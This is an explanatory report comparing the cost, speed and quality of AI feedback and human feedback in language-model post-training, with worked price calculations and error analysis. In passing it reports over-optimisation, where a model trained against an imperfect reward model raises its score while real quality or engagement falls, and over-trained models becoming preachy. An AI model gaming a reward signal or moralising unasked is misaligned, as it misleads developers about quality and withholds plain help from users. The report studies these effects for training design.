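# The cost and speed of AI feedback compared with human feedback in training, and its quality on harder tasks

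## Feedback in training and who gives it

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. Much of post-training relies on feedback, meaning judgements of how good the model's answers are. In 2022, paid people still gave nearly all of this feedback. Other language models now give a large share of it, much faster and at a small fraction of the price. It is less clear whether developers lose anything by replacing human feedback with AI feedback, and the answer may change as the tasks get more difficult.

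In this report, human feedback means people's judgements of a model's answers, and AI feedback means a language model's judgements of them. A label is one recorded judgement, such as "answer A is better than answer B". An AI judge is a language model that a developer has prompted or trained to compare, score or check answers.

### One prompt, from label to update

The standard method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The contractors first wrote good answers, from which the model learned the form of a helpful reply. They then compared the model's own answers, since people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

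*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes a prompt in which a user asks who the South African president is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change, and advises the user to check a current source. A person reads both and marks the second as better. That mark is the label, and it carries very little information because it does not record whether the person liked the correct name, the caution or the extra length.

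The label goes into the training data of a reward model, a second language model that outputs a single number for any answer. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, it predicts that a person will pick A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If the Ramaphosa answer scores 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5, the difference of 1.5 gives the Ramaphosa answer a probability of 82%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's actual choice, which is 0.20 here and would have been 1.70 if the person had picked Zuma. Training adjusts the reward model to shrink this penalty over the whole dataset. Only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same probability.

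No person takes part in the last step. The model writes new answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For InstructGPT this step drew on about 31,000 prompts without a single human label. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty when the model drifts far from its starting point, because the reward model only approximates what people want. Train too hard against an imperfect score and the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls, which is known as over-optimisation. (Newer one-stage methods skip the reward model and update the model from the labelled pairs directly. They need labels all the same.)

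### Where an AI judge replaces the person

An AI judge replaces the contractor in comparing the two answers, and the later training steps can stay the same. The developer gives the judge the prompt, both answers and an instruction, then reads the probabilities it assigns to replying "1" or "2". The label can therefore be graded, such as 60% for the first answer and 40% for the second. According to Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the judge now more commonly writes out its reasoning before it chooses.

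The practice began at Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without any human labels of harm, and called the method "RL from AI Feedback". They wrote a constitution of 16 short principles. Under one of them, the better reply is the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The model first criticised and rewrote its own answers in light of these principles, and was then trained on the rewritten versions. Next, a judge model compared pairs of answers, choosing option A or B according to one principle drawn at random for each pair.

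AI feedback was combined with human feedback from the start. People wrote the principles, the worked examples in the judge's instructions, and 42,496 of the 182,831 provocative prompts. They also gave all 135,296 labels on which of two answers was more helpful, a judgement Anthropic did not yet try to automate. The AI judge gave 182,831 labels on which answer was less harmful, about 57% of the comparisons used to train the final reward model.

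Speed was one of the stated motives. Bai and colleagues wanted to change what they were training for without collecting new labels each time. Crowdworkers on an earlier project, for example, had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The researchers later decided they preferred replies that explain the objection, but their existing human labels dated from the old instructions and still favored evasion. A written principle is quicker to amend. When over-trained models became preachy, the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage it, and they judged from an informal reading that the replies improved.

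### Labelling once, or a judge in the loop

In the set-up described so far, the judge labels a dataset once and a reward model learns from the labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a Google study, compared this with having the judge score every answer during training, which removes the need for a reward model. The judge rated each answer from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each.

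The costs of the two behave differently. When the judge labels a dataset once, its bill depends on the size of the dataset, so a developer can afford a large and expensive judge. With a judge in the loop the bill grows with the length of the run. As an illustration, a run of 1,000 updates, each on 64 prompts with 16 answers apiece, calls for just over a million judgements. That creates pressure to use a cheaper judge. Lee and colleagues did so, taking the smallest model in their family for the loop to save computing, although on summaries it matched human labels only 62.7% of the time against 78.0% for the largest. (The models trained this way still did well with human raters.)

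A person could not judge answers in the training loop fast enough. In the same illustration, they would have to score 1,024 answers before each update, which would take about seventeen hours at a minute an answer. The price ratio, meaning the cost of a human label divided by the cost of an AI label for the same item, is therefore relevant only when a developer is labelling a dataset. The realistic alternative to an AI judge in the loop is a reward model trained on human labels.

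### Rewards that need no judge

A program can check some answers automatically. In Lambert's example, the prompt is to find the sum of all primes below 20. A short program extracts the final number from the reply and returns a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs unit tests. These are called verifiable rewards, and they are neither human nor AI feedback, because no person or model judges the particular answer. Much of the recent progress of models in mathematics and programming comes from this kind of training rather than from AI judges.

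A prompt such as "explain opportunity cost" has no such check. For prompts like this, developers increasingly write a rubric, a list of criteria for the individual prompt. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request for five obscure museum artefacts, and its criteria include listing exactly five and using language that stimulates curiosity. A program could almost check the first criterion, but the second requires a judge, so scoring against a rubric is still AI feedback even when most of the criteria look mechanical.

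### Agreement, noise and bias

For example, a tired human rater and an AI judge might each compare the same 100 pairs of summaries, where the better summary in each pair is known. The human picks the wrong summary in 20 pairs, scattered at random, so these errors are noise. The AI judge gets only 10 pairs wrong, but the better summary is the shorter one in all 10, so its errors show a bias toward longer summaries.

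On this test, the AI judge gets 90 pairs right and a human rater gets 80. But if three such raters err independently and vote, the majority is right on about 90 pairs, and adding more raters raises that number further. Asking the AI judge again doesn't help, because it repeats the same 10 errors. In training, a reward model mostly averages out the human raters' scattered mistakes, but it can learn from the judge's mistakes to favor longer answers. Reinforcement learning will then train the model to write longer answers.

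Agreement is the share of cases in which two judges give the same label, which is different from accuracy. Two independent raters who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of pairs (64% where both are right and 4% where both are wrong), while two copies of a biased judge can agree every time. On real data, people agree at rates not far from 68%. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Lee and colleagues compared their best AI judge's 78% agreement with human labels on summaries to an estimate of 73–77% for agreement between people. The comparison somewhat favors the AI judge, because they kept only the pairs on which the human rater expressed high confidence.

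Lambert offers a rule of thumb that human labels are high in noise and low in bias, while AI labels are low in noise and high in bias. In *Lecture 7* of the companion course, Lambert traces this rule to informal debates in the early days of AI feedback, so it should carry only limited weight. People share biases too. Anthropic's crowdworkers tended to prefer evasive replies, and human raters are known to favour flattering or long ones. Liu and colleagues also stress that raters want different things, so some of what looks like noise is real disagreement. Known biases in AI labels can sometimes be removed by design. For example, AI judges tend to favour an answer for its position in the prompt, so Lee and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

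### Why labels go stale

A reward model learns from labeled pairs of answers that an earlier version of the model in training wrote. As training proceeds, the model's answers change, so the reward model has to score answers less and less like the ones it learned from, even though the old labels stay correct unless the facts change.

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the company's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with reward models retrained on new human labels along the way. The reward model trained on data up to 23 September 2024 predicted the human choice in 72.5% of that batch's pairs from existing conversations. On the 18 October batch its accuracy was 57.2%, so it lost most of its advantage over chance (50%) within a month. A reward model retrained with the October data scored 72.1% on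 October's pairs but 55.7% on November's. Meta also changed some of the questions it asked annotators during the project, and user traffic shifted, so outdated model answers in the training data may not explain all of the drop.

Feedback goes stale as the model changes, so developers have to keep buying it. Speed also affects quality, because slow labels describe an older model. In the typical contract Lambert describes, human comparisons arrive over six weeks. An AI judge used during training avoids this form of staleness because it scores the model's current answers, but any bias it has remains.

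Fresh labels do not prevent over-optimisation either. The reward model trained on user traffic scored answers from Meta's twelfth version higher than the previous version's answers 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range. But in the live test, Meta's measure of engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The preferences used were mainly human, so this failure is not limited to AI judges.

### Three senses of "hard"

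How well AI feedback works on harder tasks depends on what makes them hard. A task can be hard to do, hard to check or hard to define. Moving a large program to a new database is hard to do and may take a skilled engineer several days, but if the program has a thorough test suite, the tests can check the result in minutes without a judge. A long proof with one subtle gap is hard to check because an expert may read it for days and miss the gap, even though everybody accepts the standard for a valid proof. The same proof becomes easy to check if it is written in a formal language for a proof checker. A good research proposal is hard to define. Two good researchers may disagree about whether a proposal deserves funding, and the eventual result does not fully settle the matter, since a sensible gamble can fail.

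RLHF relies on the idea that telling a good answer from a bad one is easier than producing a good one. This is clearly true for the software task, but it may not be for the proof. For the proposal, it is unclear what would make a judgement correct, so the main thing to measure is agreement with experts. Evidence about one sense of difficulty may not apply to the others. If a judge grades competition mathematics well when given a reference answer (a known correct answer), that is little evidence that it can grade proofs without one, and even less that it can grade research proposals.

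### Three claims to test

The economic argument for AI feedback rests on three claims. The first is that AI labels cost less. Lambert puts the cost of a human comparison at a dollar or more and that of an AI comparison at under a cent. The second is that AI labels arrive sooner, which matters more the faster labels become outdated. The third is that they are good enough, meaning that a model trained on them is at least as good as one trained on the human labels that could have been collected with the same budget and time.

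The case for AI feedback depends mostly on the claim that AI labels are as good as human ones. Their low price and quick delivery let a developer buy many more labels, which reduces the effect of random errors but not of bias. In 2023 Lee and colleagues found that human raters liked models trained on AI labels about as well as models trained on human labels for summaries and helpful dialogue, which an ordinary reader can judge. The claim is much less secure for tasks such as a proof that the human rater cannot follow, but human labels may also be poor there, and AI labels only have to match them.

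## What a judgement costs and how long it takes

Claims about price and speed are easier to check than claims about quality, because several researchers have published what they paid and how long they waited. They estimate that a human label costs from about 10 to more than 1,000 times as much as an AI label. Their estimates range from 30 cents to more than $10 for a human label, and from a small fraction of a cent to six cents for an AI label.

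### Sixty-seven cents against six

Lee and colleagues show their full arithmetic, so their estimate is the easiest to rework. Annotators read a Reddit post and two summaries of it, about 304 words in total, and picked the better summary. In 2023, Google Cloud's annotation service charged between $90 and $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words each. The midpoint is about 11 cents per unit, or 67 cents per comparison.

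For the AI label they priced two calls to GPT-4, one for each order of the summaries. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words (100 tokens are roughly 75 English words), and providers charge separately for tokens read and tokens written. Each call had 830 tokens of input and a 61-token explanation as output. GPT-4 then cost 3 cents per 1,000 input tokens and 6 cents per 1,000 output tokens, so the price of one label was

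2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 = $0.057.

That gives a price ratio of just under 12.

The researchers paid neither price, because they took their human labels from an existing OpenAI dataset and their AI labels from Google's own PaLM 2 model rather than GPT-4. The human price depends only on the number of words, so 304 words of algebra would cost the same to label as 304 words of everyday conversation. Lee and colleagues name three costs that they left out: training the annotators, paying experts instead of crowdworkers, and setting up the AI labelling. The first two would raise the human price and the third would raise the AI price. All three are likely to be larger for difficult material.

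### One project, four ratios

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented a cheap way to test training methods. Researchers could try several methods on simulated human feedback, then repeat only the best one with real people. The Stanford group estimated that one experiment would cost $3,150 and take several days with people, compared with $70 and several hours with AI judges. By that estimate human feedback costs 45 times as much, but the project has produced at least three other ratios.

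| Item | Human price | AI price | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full experiment | $3,150 | $70 | 45 |
| 1,000 labels for training | $300 | $6 | 50 |
| 1,000 labels for evaluation | $300 | $12 | 25 |
| 1,000 labels, according to the project's conference slides | $2,000 | $14 | 143 |

The $70 covered 10,000 training labels and 805 evaluation labels. On average, a training label cost half as much as an evaluation label, because half the training labels were coin flips, which are free. Dubois and colleagues had found that a single GPT-4 judge was much more consistent than people are, which made training look easier than it would be with real raters. They therefore reversed a quarter of the AI labels at random. The simplest way to do this is to replace half the labels with coin flips, since a coin flip matches the original label half the time. A developer who wants good labels would pay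 for all of them, so 25 is a fairer ratio than 50.

The ratio of about 140 comes from Dubois and colleagues' slides on the project. The AI price there is close to the others, so almost all of the difference between the ratios of 25 and 143 comes from the human price, which is nearly seven times higher. The slides include no explanation for this. The higher price may be what a professional labelling company would have charged, since the $300 was the pay of crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

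*AlpacaEval*, a follow-up tool, compares a range of AI judges with the same crowdworkers. Its main GPT-4 judge cost $13.60 per 1,000 labels. A judge built on Llama 3 70B, a smaller open model, cost 40 cents, or 1/750 of the crowdworkers' price. The Llama judge agreed with the human majority almost as often as the GPT-4 judge did (67.5% against 69.2%). However, it had a stronger bias towards longer answers, which prices and agreement rates don't show. When one answer was clearly longer, it chose that answer 79% of the time, compared with 68% for the GPT-4 judge and 64% for people.

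Lambert roughly estimates that an AI label costs under a cent and a human label costs $1 to more than $10, which makes the human label at least 100 times as expensive, and possibly more than 1,000 times. The AI example is GPT-4o, already an old model. Lambert adds that human labour costs stay roughly flat while models of a given quality keep getting cheaper.

### The same label at today's prices

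In 2023, GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. Anthropic's strongest public model now costs $8 and $40, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. Mid-range models have become much cheaper. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 and $10, and OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Sol.

Lee and colleagues priced an AI label at 5.7 cents. With the same two calls and the same number of tokens, that label would cost about 1.8 cents from Fable 5.2 and 0.45 cents from Sonnet 5.5. If a human label still costs 67 cents, it costs 37 times as much as Fable's and 148 times as much as Sonnet's. Anthropic halves its prices for batch jobs, which it processes when capacity is free, so a human label would cost nearly 300 times as much as a batch label from Sonnet.

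These figures assume that the judge writes only a 61-token explanation. If each call produced 1,000 tokens of reasoning instead, a label would cost 2.3 cents from Sonnet 5.5 and 9.3 cents from Fable 5.2. The ratios would fall to 29 and 7, and the second is lower than the 2023 ratio. Lower token prices reduce the cost of a label only if the judge doesn't use many more tokens. Lambert's figure of "under a cent" still holds for a mid-range judge that answers briefly, but it is too low for a strong judge that reasons.

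### Costs missing from the human price

Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, compared people with language models on 174 Reddit comments containing the word "they". Annotators decided whether "they" in each comment meant several people, nobody in particular or one specific person. This is linguistic annotation rather than training feedback, but the payment records are unusually clear.

Hartmann recruited 41 crowdworkers who described themselves as skilled in English and paid them £15 an hour, which came to $40.98 per 100 labels. Many of the labels were poor, and Hartmann kept the work of only 18 people. Every 100 usable labels therefore cost about $93 ($40.98 × 41/18). Local students cost $68.75 per 100 labels, which was more than the crowdworkers' original price but less than the price of their usable labels.

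The selection rule explains part of this increase. Hartmann removed people who did worse than chance on comments that required them to open the original discussion, then kept the better half of those who remained. Keeping only the better half discards a lot of work even if everybody is careful. The rule also requires known correct answers, which buyers of ordinary training labels have only for a few test questions mixed in with the rest.

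The unfiltered crowdworkers cost $59.82 per 100 correct labels and the students $85.13, because the students' higher accuracy (80.8% against 68.5%) didn't fully make up for their higher pay. Which group is cheaper overall depends on how much harm a wrong label does.

Using human annotators also helped expose a flaw in the instructions, a benefit the price doesn't reflect. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, and only one of the 73 people did better. The people who remained after filtering averaged 78.5%. But some of their mistakes arose because the instructions told annotators to treat "everyone" as plural, although the definitions suggested otherwise. The models tended to follow the instruction as written, while people often followed the underlying logic, and their comments led Hartmann to revise the categories. A developer who labels a whole dataset with an AI judge may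 not discover this sort of flaw until after training.

Other projects have similar overheads. Dubois and colleagues tested 34 crowdworkers on 25 questions and hired the 16 who agreed with the researchers most. To create the test, five of the researchers labelled examples themselves. They later removed one worker whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. The $300 per 1,000 labels covers the crowdworkers' pay but not the researchers' time.

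Hartmann spent far less on the models than on people but declined to give a figure, arguing that AI companies sell their services at a considerable loss. If so, AI prices could rise and narrow the gap. If they rose fivefold, a human label would still cost about 30 times as much as the short summary label from Sonnet 5.5, but a stronger judge that reasons at length would lose most of its price advantage. Hartmann also cites a project by the linguists Morin and Marttinen Larsson, who used GPT-5 to annotate more than 140,000 lines of text and reported $104 in fees. If that sum covers the whole job, each line cost less than a tenth of a cent.

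### Costs missing from the AI price

Before an AI judge can label anything, somebody has to write its instructions. For simple comparisons this may take an afternoon. Rubrics are more expensive because each prompt needs its own. If an expert paid $90 an hour takes half an hour to write one, it costs $45. A training run that goes through the prompts ten times, producing 16 answers to each prompt every time, would use that rubric to grade 160 answers, which adds about 28 cents to the cost of each. That is many times the price of a short call to the judge. If the developer wants only one label for the prompt, the rubric adds the full $45 to the cost of that label, and it might be cheaper to have the expert judge the answer directly.

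Checking the judge's reliability also requires human labels. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) work out this cost for a medical example, assuming that an expert takes five minutes per label and charges $500 an hour, or $41.67 per label. Checking the judge on 50 randomly chosen items would cost $2,083. Their method picks items on which the judge agrees with other AI models about as much as it does across the whole dataset. In this example, 25 such items gave as accurate an estimate of the judge's reliability as 50 random ones, saving $1,042. This saving is an average, and the method beat random selection in only 54% of individual trials.

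Checking the judge costs the same no matter how many labels it goes on to produce. A $2,083 check adds 21 cents to the cost of each label if there are 10,000 labels, and a fifth of a cent if there are a million. AI feedback is therefore cheapest per label in large projects that keep the same judge and kind of task. A developer who moves to a new field or replaces the judge may have to pay for the check again.

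Calling the judge repeatedly multiplies the token cost and doesn't always improve the label. Lee and colleagues asked their judge for 16 separate explanations per pair and averaged the results. At the GPT-4 prices they used, this would have cost about 91 cents per label, more than a human label. It also reduced agreement with human raters from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on the settings.

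*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares how much computing different ways of improving an AI judge require. It tests small Qwen 3 models, the largest with 4 billion parameters. On difficult chat comparisons, the largest model was right 60% of the time when it answered immediately. Asking it three times and combining the answers tripled the computing and raised accuracy to only 62%. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt took about seven times the computing and raised accuracy to 69%. A rubric also gave 69%, with only a third more computing than answering immediately. Letting the model reason first took 1.9 times the computing and gave 79%. Reasoning was clearly the best use of extra computing here, but stronger models can reason at much greater length, so a developer can't assume that it will only double the computing.

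The largest hidden cost arises when an AI judge scores every answer during training. In their main reinforcement learning set-up, Dubois and colleagues ran 390 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 200,000 answers per run. They scored these with a reward model trained on 10,000 labels. If an AI judge had scored every answer instead, at the 1.2 cents they paid for an evaluation label, the total would have been about $2,400. The 10,000 human labels cost $3,000, so human feedback would have cost only 1.25 times as much in total, despite costing 25 times as much per label. This overstates the problem somewhat, because scoring one answer takes fewer tokens than comparing two, and the researchers note that performance usually peaked early in the run.

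### Six weeks or a few hours

A developer who wants human labels usually buys them from a company that recruits and manages the raters. In the textbook chapter *Preference Data*, Lambert describes a fairly small contract of about $500,000. Buyer and seller first agree on detailed instructions, and the labels then arrive in weekly batches over six weeks. The early batches are partly for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of them. The buyer hopes the data will visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. For subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and programming, the buyer has to reserve raters weeks in advance, and new, lesser-known customers may wait longer.

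At Lambert's prices of $1 to $10 per label, $500,000 buys between 50,000 and 500,000 human labels. An AI judge at one cent per label would produce the same number for $500 to $5,000. The main GPT-4 judge in *AlpacaEval* took 1,455 seconds per 1,000 labels, so 50,000 labels would take about 20 hours and 500,000 would take just over eight days. Running more calls in parallel would shorten this, within the provider's usage limits.

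Most of the delay in human labelling comes from recruiting people, testing them, explaining the task and correcting misunderstandings. The labelling itself can be quick. The crowdworkers in *AlpacaEval* took about 37 seconds per label, and at that pace 16 people working at the same time could produce 10,000 labels in six and a half hours. A company that keeps a trained group of raters on call can therefore remove much of the delay on easy tasks, but not on tasks where each judgement takes hours.

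Fast labels are most useful when the model is changing quickly. Meta's reward models became outdated within a month, sooner than a six-week labelling contract would finish. Lambert warns that labels also become outdated if the buyer can't use them in training straight away. A developer with an AI judge can generate new answers, label them and retrain the reward model several times in those six weeks.

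Speed also makes it easier to change the rules, as Anthropic did when its models became preachy. Sonnet 5.5 could relabel a dataset the size of Anthropic's (182,831 comparisons) for about $830 if the pairs were as long as Lee and colleagues' summaries. Human labels at 67 cents each would cost about $122,000. At Sonnet's price, a developer could try several versions of a rule and compare the resulting models.

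An AI judge is fast enough to apply a badly written rule to the whole dataset in a day. When human raters work in weekly batches, there are several chances for the buyer to notice the problem or for the raters to ask what the rule means. A cautious developer would have the AI judge label a few hundred examples first and have people read them, which would still save most of the time.

Getting AI labels faster also costs more. Batch processing is half price, but a developer can't use it when each training step has to wait for the scores. For some models, providers sell a fast mode at twice the normal price, so an urgent label can cost four times as much as a batched one. Some AI judges aren't very fast. One of the GPT-4 judges in *AlpacaEval* took 17,982 seconds per 1,000 labels, about half as long as the crowdworkers.

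### What experts cost

Human feedback costs more when a task requires an expert, because experts earn more per hour and take longer over each judgement. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, tracks the hourly rates that companies advertise for people who write and judge training data. In the four weeks to 4 December 2026, the median rate for mathematics and science roles open to US residents was $90. In law, medicine and finance, companies' medians ranged from $24 to $300.

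These are advertised rates, and actual pay may differ. Developers pay more than workers receive, because the company between them takes a share. The wide range suggests that "expert" covers very different people. For example, the median across all countries for medicine and nursing roles ran from $37 at one company to $180 at another, and the lower-paid roles may need less specialised training.

Higher pay accounts for only a small part of the increase in cost. The crowdworkers for *AlpacaFarm* earned a median of $21 an hour in 2023, so $90 an hour is about four times as much and $300 is about 14 times as much. The time each judgement takes can grow by much more. The crowdworkers spent about 37 seconds on each pair of answers. Unell and colleagues assume that an expert needs five minutes to check a medical text, which is eight times as long, and note that some labelling tasks take cancer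 specialists several hours. Four hours would be almost 400 times as long.

The extra cost of human feedback on a hard task also depends on why the task is hard. If it is hard to do but easy to check, an expert may need only a few minutes. The cost rises most when the task is hard to check, because the expert has to follow the whole argument or repeat part of the work. If the task is hard to define, one expert's opinion may not be enough, and asking three experts triples the cost.

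### An easy judgement and a hard one

Two examples at current prices show how the ratio can change. The easy one is comparing two summaries, the task that Lee and colleagues priced. The hard one is deciding whether a long technical report is correct. The report is assumed to be about 125,000 tokens long, which Anthropic gives as the length of a typical research paper in PDF form. The other assumptions are that an expert on $90 an hour needs four hours to check it, and that the AI judge reads it once and writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning. Fable 5.2 is the judge in both examples.

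| | Easy: choose between two summaries | Hard: check a long technical report |
|---|---|---|
| Human price | $0.67 | $360 |
| Tokens the judge reads | 1,660 (two calls) | 125,000 |
| Tokens the judge writes | 122 (two calls) | 20,000 |
| AI price | $0.018 | $1.80 |
| Price ratio | 37 | 200 |
| Saving per label | $0.65 | $358 |

The AI price is about 100 times higher for the hard task than for the easy one, but the human price is more than 500 times higher, so the ratio of human to AI price grows. The saving in dollars grows even more, from about $6,500 per 10,000 labels on the easy task to almost $3.6 million on the hard one. Labeling the hard task would also take humans 40,000 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work for 100 experts.

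The result depends heavily on how long the expert takes. At $90 an hour, the ratio is higher for the hard task than for the easy one only if the expert needs more than about 44 minutes. An experienced reviewer who spots a fatal error on the second page might need ten minutes, which would make the ratio about 8.

The ratio also depends on how thoroughly the AI judge works. It would fall below 37 if the judging cost more than about $9.70, which would pay for five readings of the kind in the table. A judge might also act as an agent and run calculations or look up references. If it took 100 steps, wrote 1,000 tokens at each one and had the full report in its input every time, it would cost about $104 at the normal input price, and the ratio would be only 3.5. With caching, providers can store text that a model has already read and charge much less to use it again. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges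 $0.20 per million stored tokens instead of $8, which would reduce the cost to about $7.50 and raise the ratio to 48. Both cost estimates ignore the notes that the judge would add to its input as it worked. On tasks like this, caching can affect the cost more than the choice of model does.

Records of an AI agent's work raise the same issue. Anthropic's price page gives an example of an hour of coding that uses 65,000 tokens. If the record of that hour were equally long, Fable 5.2 could read it for 52 cents. The record of an eight-hour task might come to 520,000 tokens and cost $4.16 to read. The price per token can also rise with length. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, the model normally costs $10 per million input tokens, but the rate doubles for the whole request once the prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, so reading the eight-hour record with Astra would cost $10.40. Anthropic charges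 the same rate at any length up to a million tokens.

The ratio of human to AI cost is highest when the material is short but only an expensive specialist can judge it. In Unell and colleagues' medical example, a human label costs $41.67. Using Fable 5.2 to read 2,000 tokens and write another 2,000 would cost just under 10 cents, for a ratio of more than 400. The AI price depends only on the amount of text, not on the expertise needed to judge it. The high ratio therefore reflects the specialist's fee and is not evidence that the model can do the specialist's job.

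Using an AI judge throughout training can be expensive even at these ratios. The example run described earlier needs just over a million judgements. On the easy task, one short call per answer would cost about $2,300 with Sonnet 5.5 and $9,300 with Fable 5.2. Training a reward model instead would require 10,000 human labels, which would cost $6,700, less than the stronger judge. On the hard task, the judge would cost $1.8 million and 10,000 expert labels would cost $3.6 million. The reward model would also need computing power to read a million long reports. A developer would probably avoid both costs by making the run much smaller, using a cheaper judge for most answers, or looking for tasks that a program can check.

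## How many cheap judgements replace an expensive one

If an AI judge makes more mistakes than a person, a developer needs more of its labels to get the same information, which reduces the saving. The number of extra labels needed is fairly easy to calculate when the mistakes are random, but when they are systematic, no number may be enough.

### The value of a label with random errors

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new model's answers beat the old model's, and the judge picks the wrong answer in a random share e of comparisons. If the true win rate is p, the measured win rate will average (1 − 2e)p + e, a standard result that appears in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015). With an error rate of 25%, a true win rate of 60% is measured as 55% on average, and 70% as 60%.

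A developer who knows the error rate e can correct the measured proportion by subtracting e and dividing by 1 − 2e. When the error rate is 25%, this means dividing by a half, which also doubles the chance variation in the result. Chance variation shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so the developer needs four times as many labels to compensate. In general, a label with error rate e is worth (1 − 2e)² of a perfectly accurate one.

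| Error rate | Value compared with an accurate label | Labels needed to replace one accurate label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 6.3 |
| 35% | 0.09 | 11 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.01 | 100 |

The formula is exact when the true win rate is 50%, but it underestimates how many noisy labels are needed when the rate is far from 50%. At a true win rate of 90%, it takes about nine labels with a 25% error rate to replace one accurate label.

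If an AI judge's errors are random and a human label costs 11 times as much as an AI label, roughly the 2023 ratio for comparing summaries, AI labels lose their advantage at an error rate of about 35%. At that rate, eleven AI labels are worth as much as one accurate human label. The current ratio is 37 for a strong judge that answers briefly, which puts the break-even error rate at 42%. If the same judge reasons at length and the ratio falls to 7, the break-even rate is 31%.

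Van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, use this sort of calculation as a rule for choosing which labels to buy. In the simplest case, the buyer multiplies the price of each kind of label by the number needed to replace an accurate one, then buys the kind with the lowest result. An AI label that costs 5.7 cents and is wrong 25% of the time comes to 23 cents, compared with 67 cents for an error-free human label.

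### Allowing for human error

Human labels have errors too, and their error rate can be estimated from how often raters agree. If two raters are equally reliable, err independently, and agree on a share a of comparisons, each rater's label is worth 2a − 1 of an accurate one. OpenAI's contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, so by this formula each of their labels was worth 0.45 of an accurate one, and about 16% of their labels were wrong.

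At 67 cents each, human labels with this error rate would cost $1.48 for the equivalent of one accurate label. Fewer than two AI labels with 25% error would replace one of these human labels, compared with four to replace an accurate one. If a human label costs 11 times as much as an AI label, the AI judge breaks even at an error rate of 40%, up from 35% when the human labels are accurate.

The best-known early comparison, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023), is even more favourable to AI judges. GPT-4's judgements of chatbot answers matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other, according to the summary in *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026). If GPT-4 and the human judges all err independently, this means an AI label is worth as much as a human one, and the developer saves the full difference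 in price.

That assumption is doubtful. If people and AI judges both favour long answers, they will make many of the same wrong choices, and their agreement will make both look more accurate than they are. When raters simply want different things, the formula counts their disagreement as error and underestimates their accuracy.

### Errors that more labels cannot remove

For an average estimated from n labels, the expected squared error is

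bias² + variance / n.

Buying more labels reduces sampling error but not the judge's bias. Suppose the new model writes longer answers than the old one, the two are equally good, and the AI judge's bias toward length adds four percentage points to the new model's win rate. The typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is 6.4 points with 100 AI labels, 4.3 with 1,000 and 4.0 with a million. About 156 accurate human labels, which cost about $105 at 67 cents each, also have a typical error of 4.0 points, so any larger human sample has a smaller typical error than an unlimited number of AI labels. If the judge's bias were only one point, matching an unlimited number of AI labels would take 2,500 human labels.

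Bias can also reverse a ranking. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* for a judge that is worse than the models it assesses. For example, a judge might answer 80 out of 100 yes/no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right plus another 5, and model B gets the same 80 plus another 10. If the developer marks both models against the judge's answers, A loses 5 points for its extra correct answers and B loses 10, so A scores 95 and B scores 90, although B is the better model.

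A judge that usually agrees with the truth can still rank models wrongly. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85% agreement could have a bias of up to 15 points in either direction, so in the worst case it could reliably rank two models only if they differed by more than 30 points. The best models often differ by a few points at most. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) includes a similar warning that in near ties, even a modest bias left after correction can make the worse model appear better.

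Removing a known preference from the judge's scores is risky unless the developer knows the preference is a mistake. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports a test on a dataset with seven answers per prompt, in which longer answers really did rank higher. The method found 58% of the top two answers without a correction for length and 52% with it. The correction helped on another dataset, where length was unrelated to quality.

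In a recent experiment, 5,000 AI labels added little to 200 human ones. Von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, assessed systems that look up documents before answering a question. They estimated how often a system behaved properly, meaning that it answered correctly when the search had found the right documents and declined to answer when it hadn't. With 200 human-labelled examples, the 95% interval for this rate was 0.094 wide. Adding 5,000 examples labelled by GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, narrowed it only to 0.080, and the average error barely changed.

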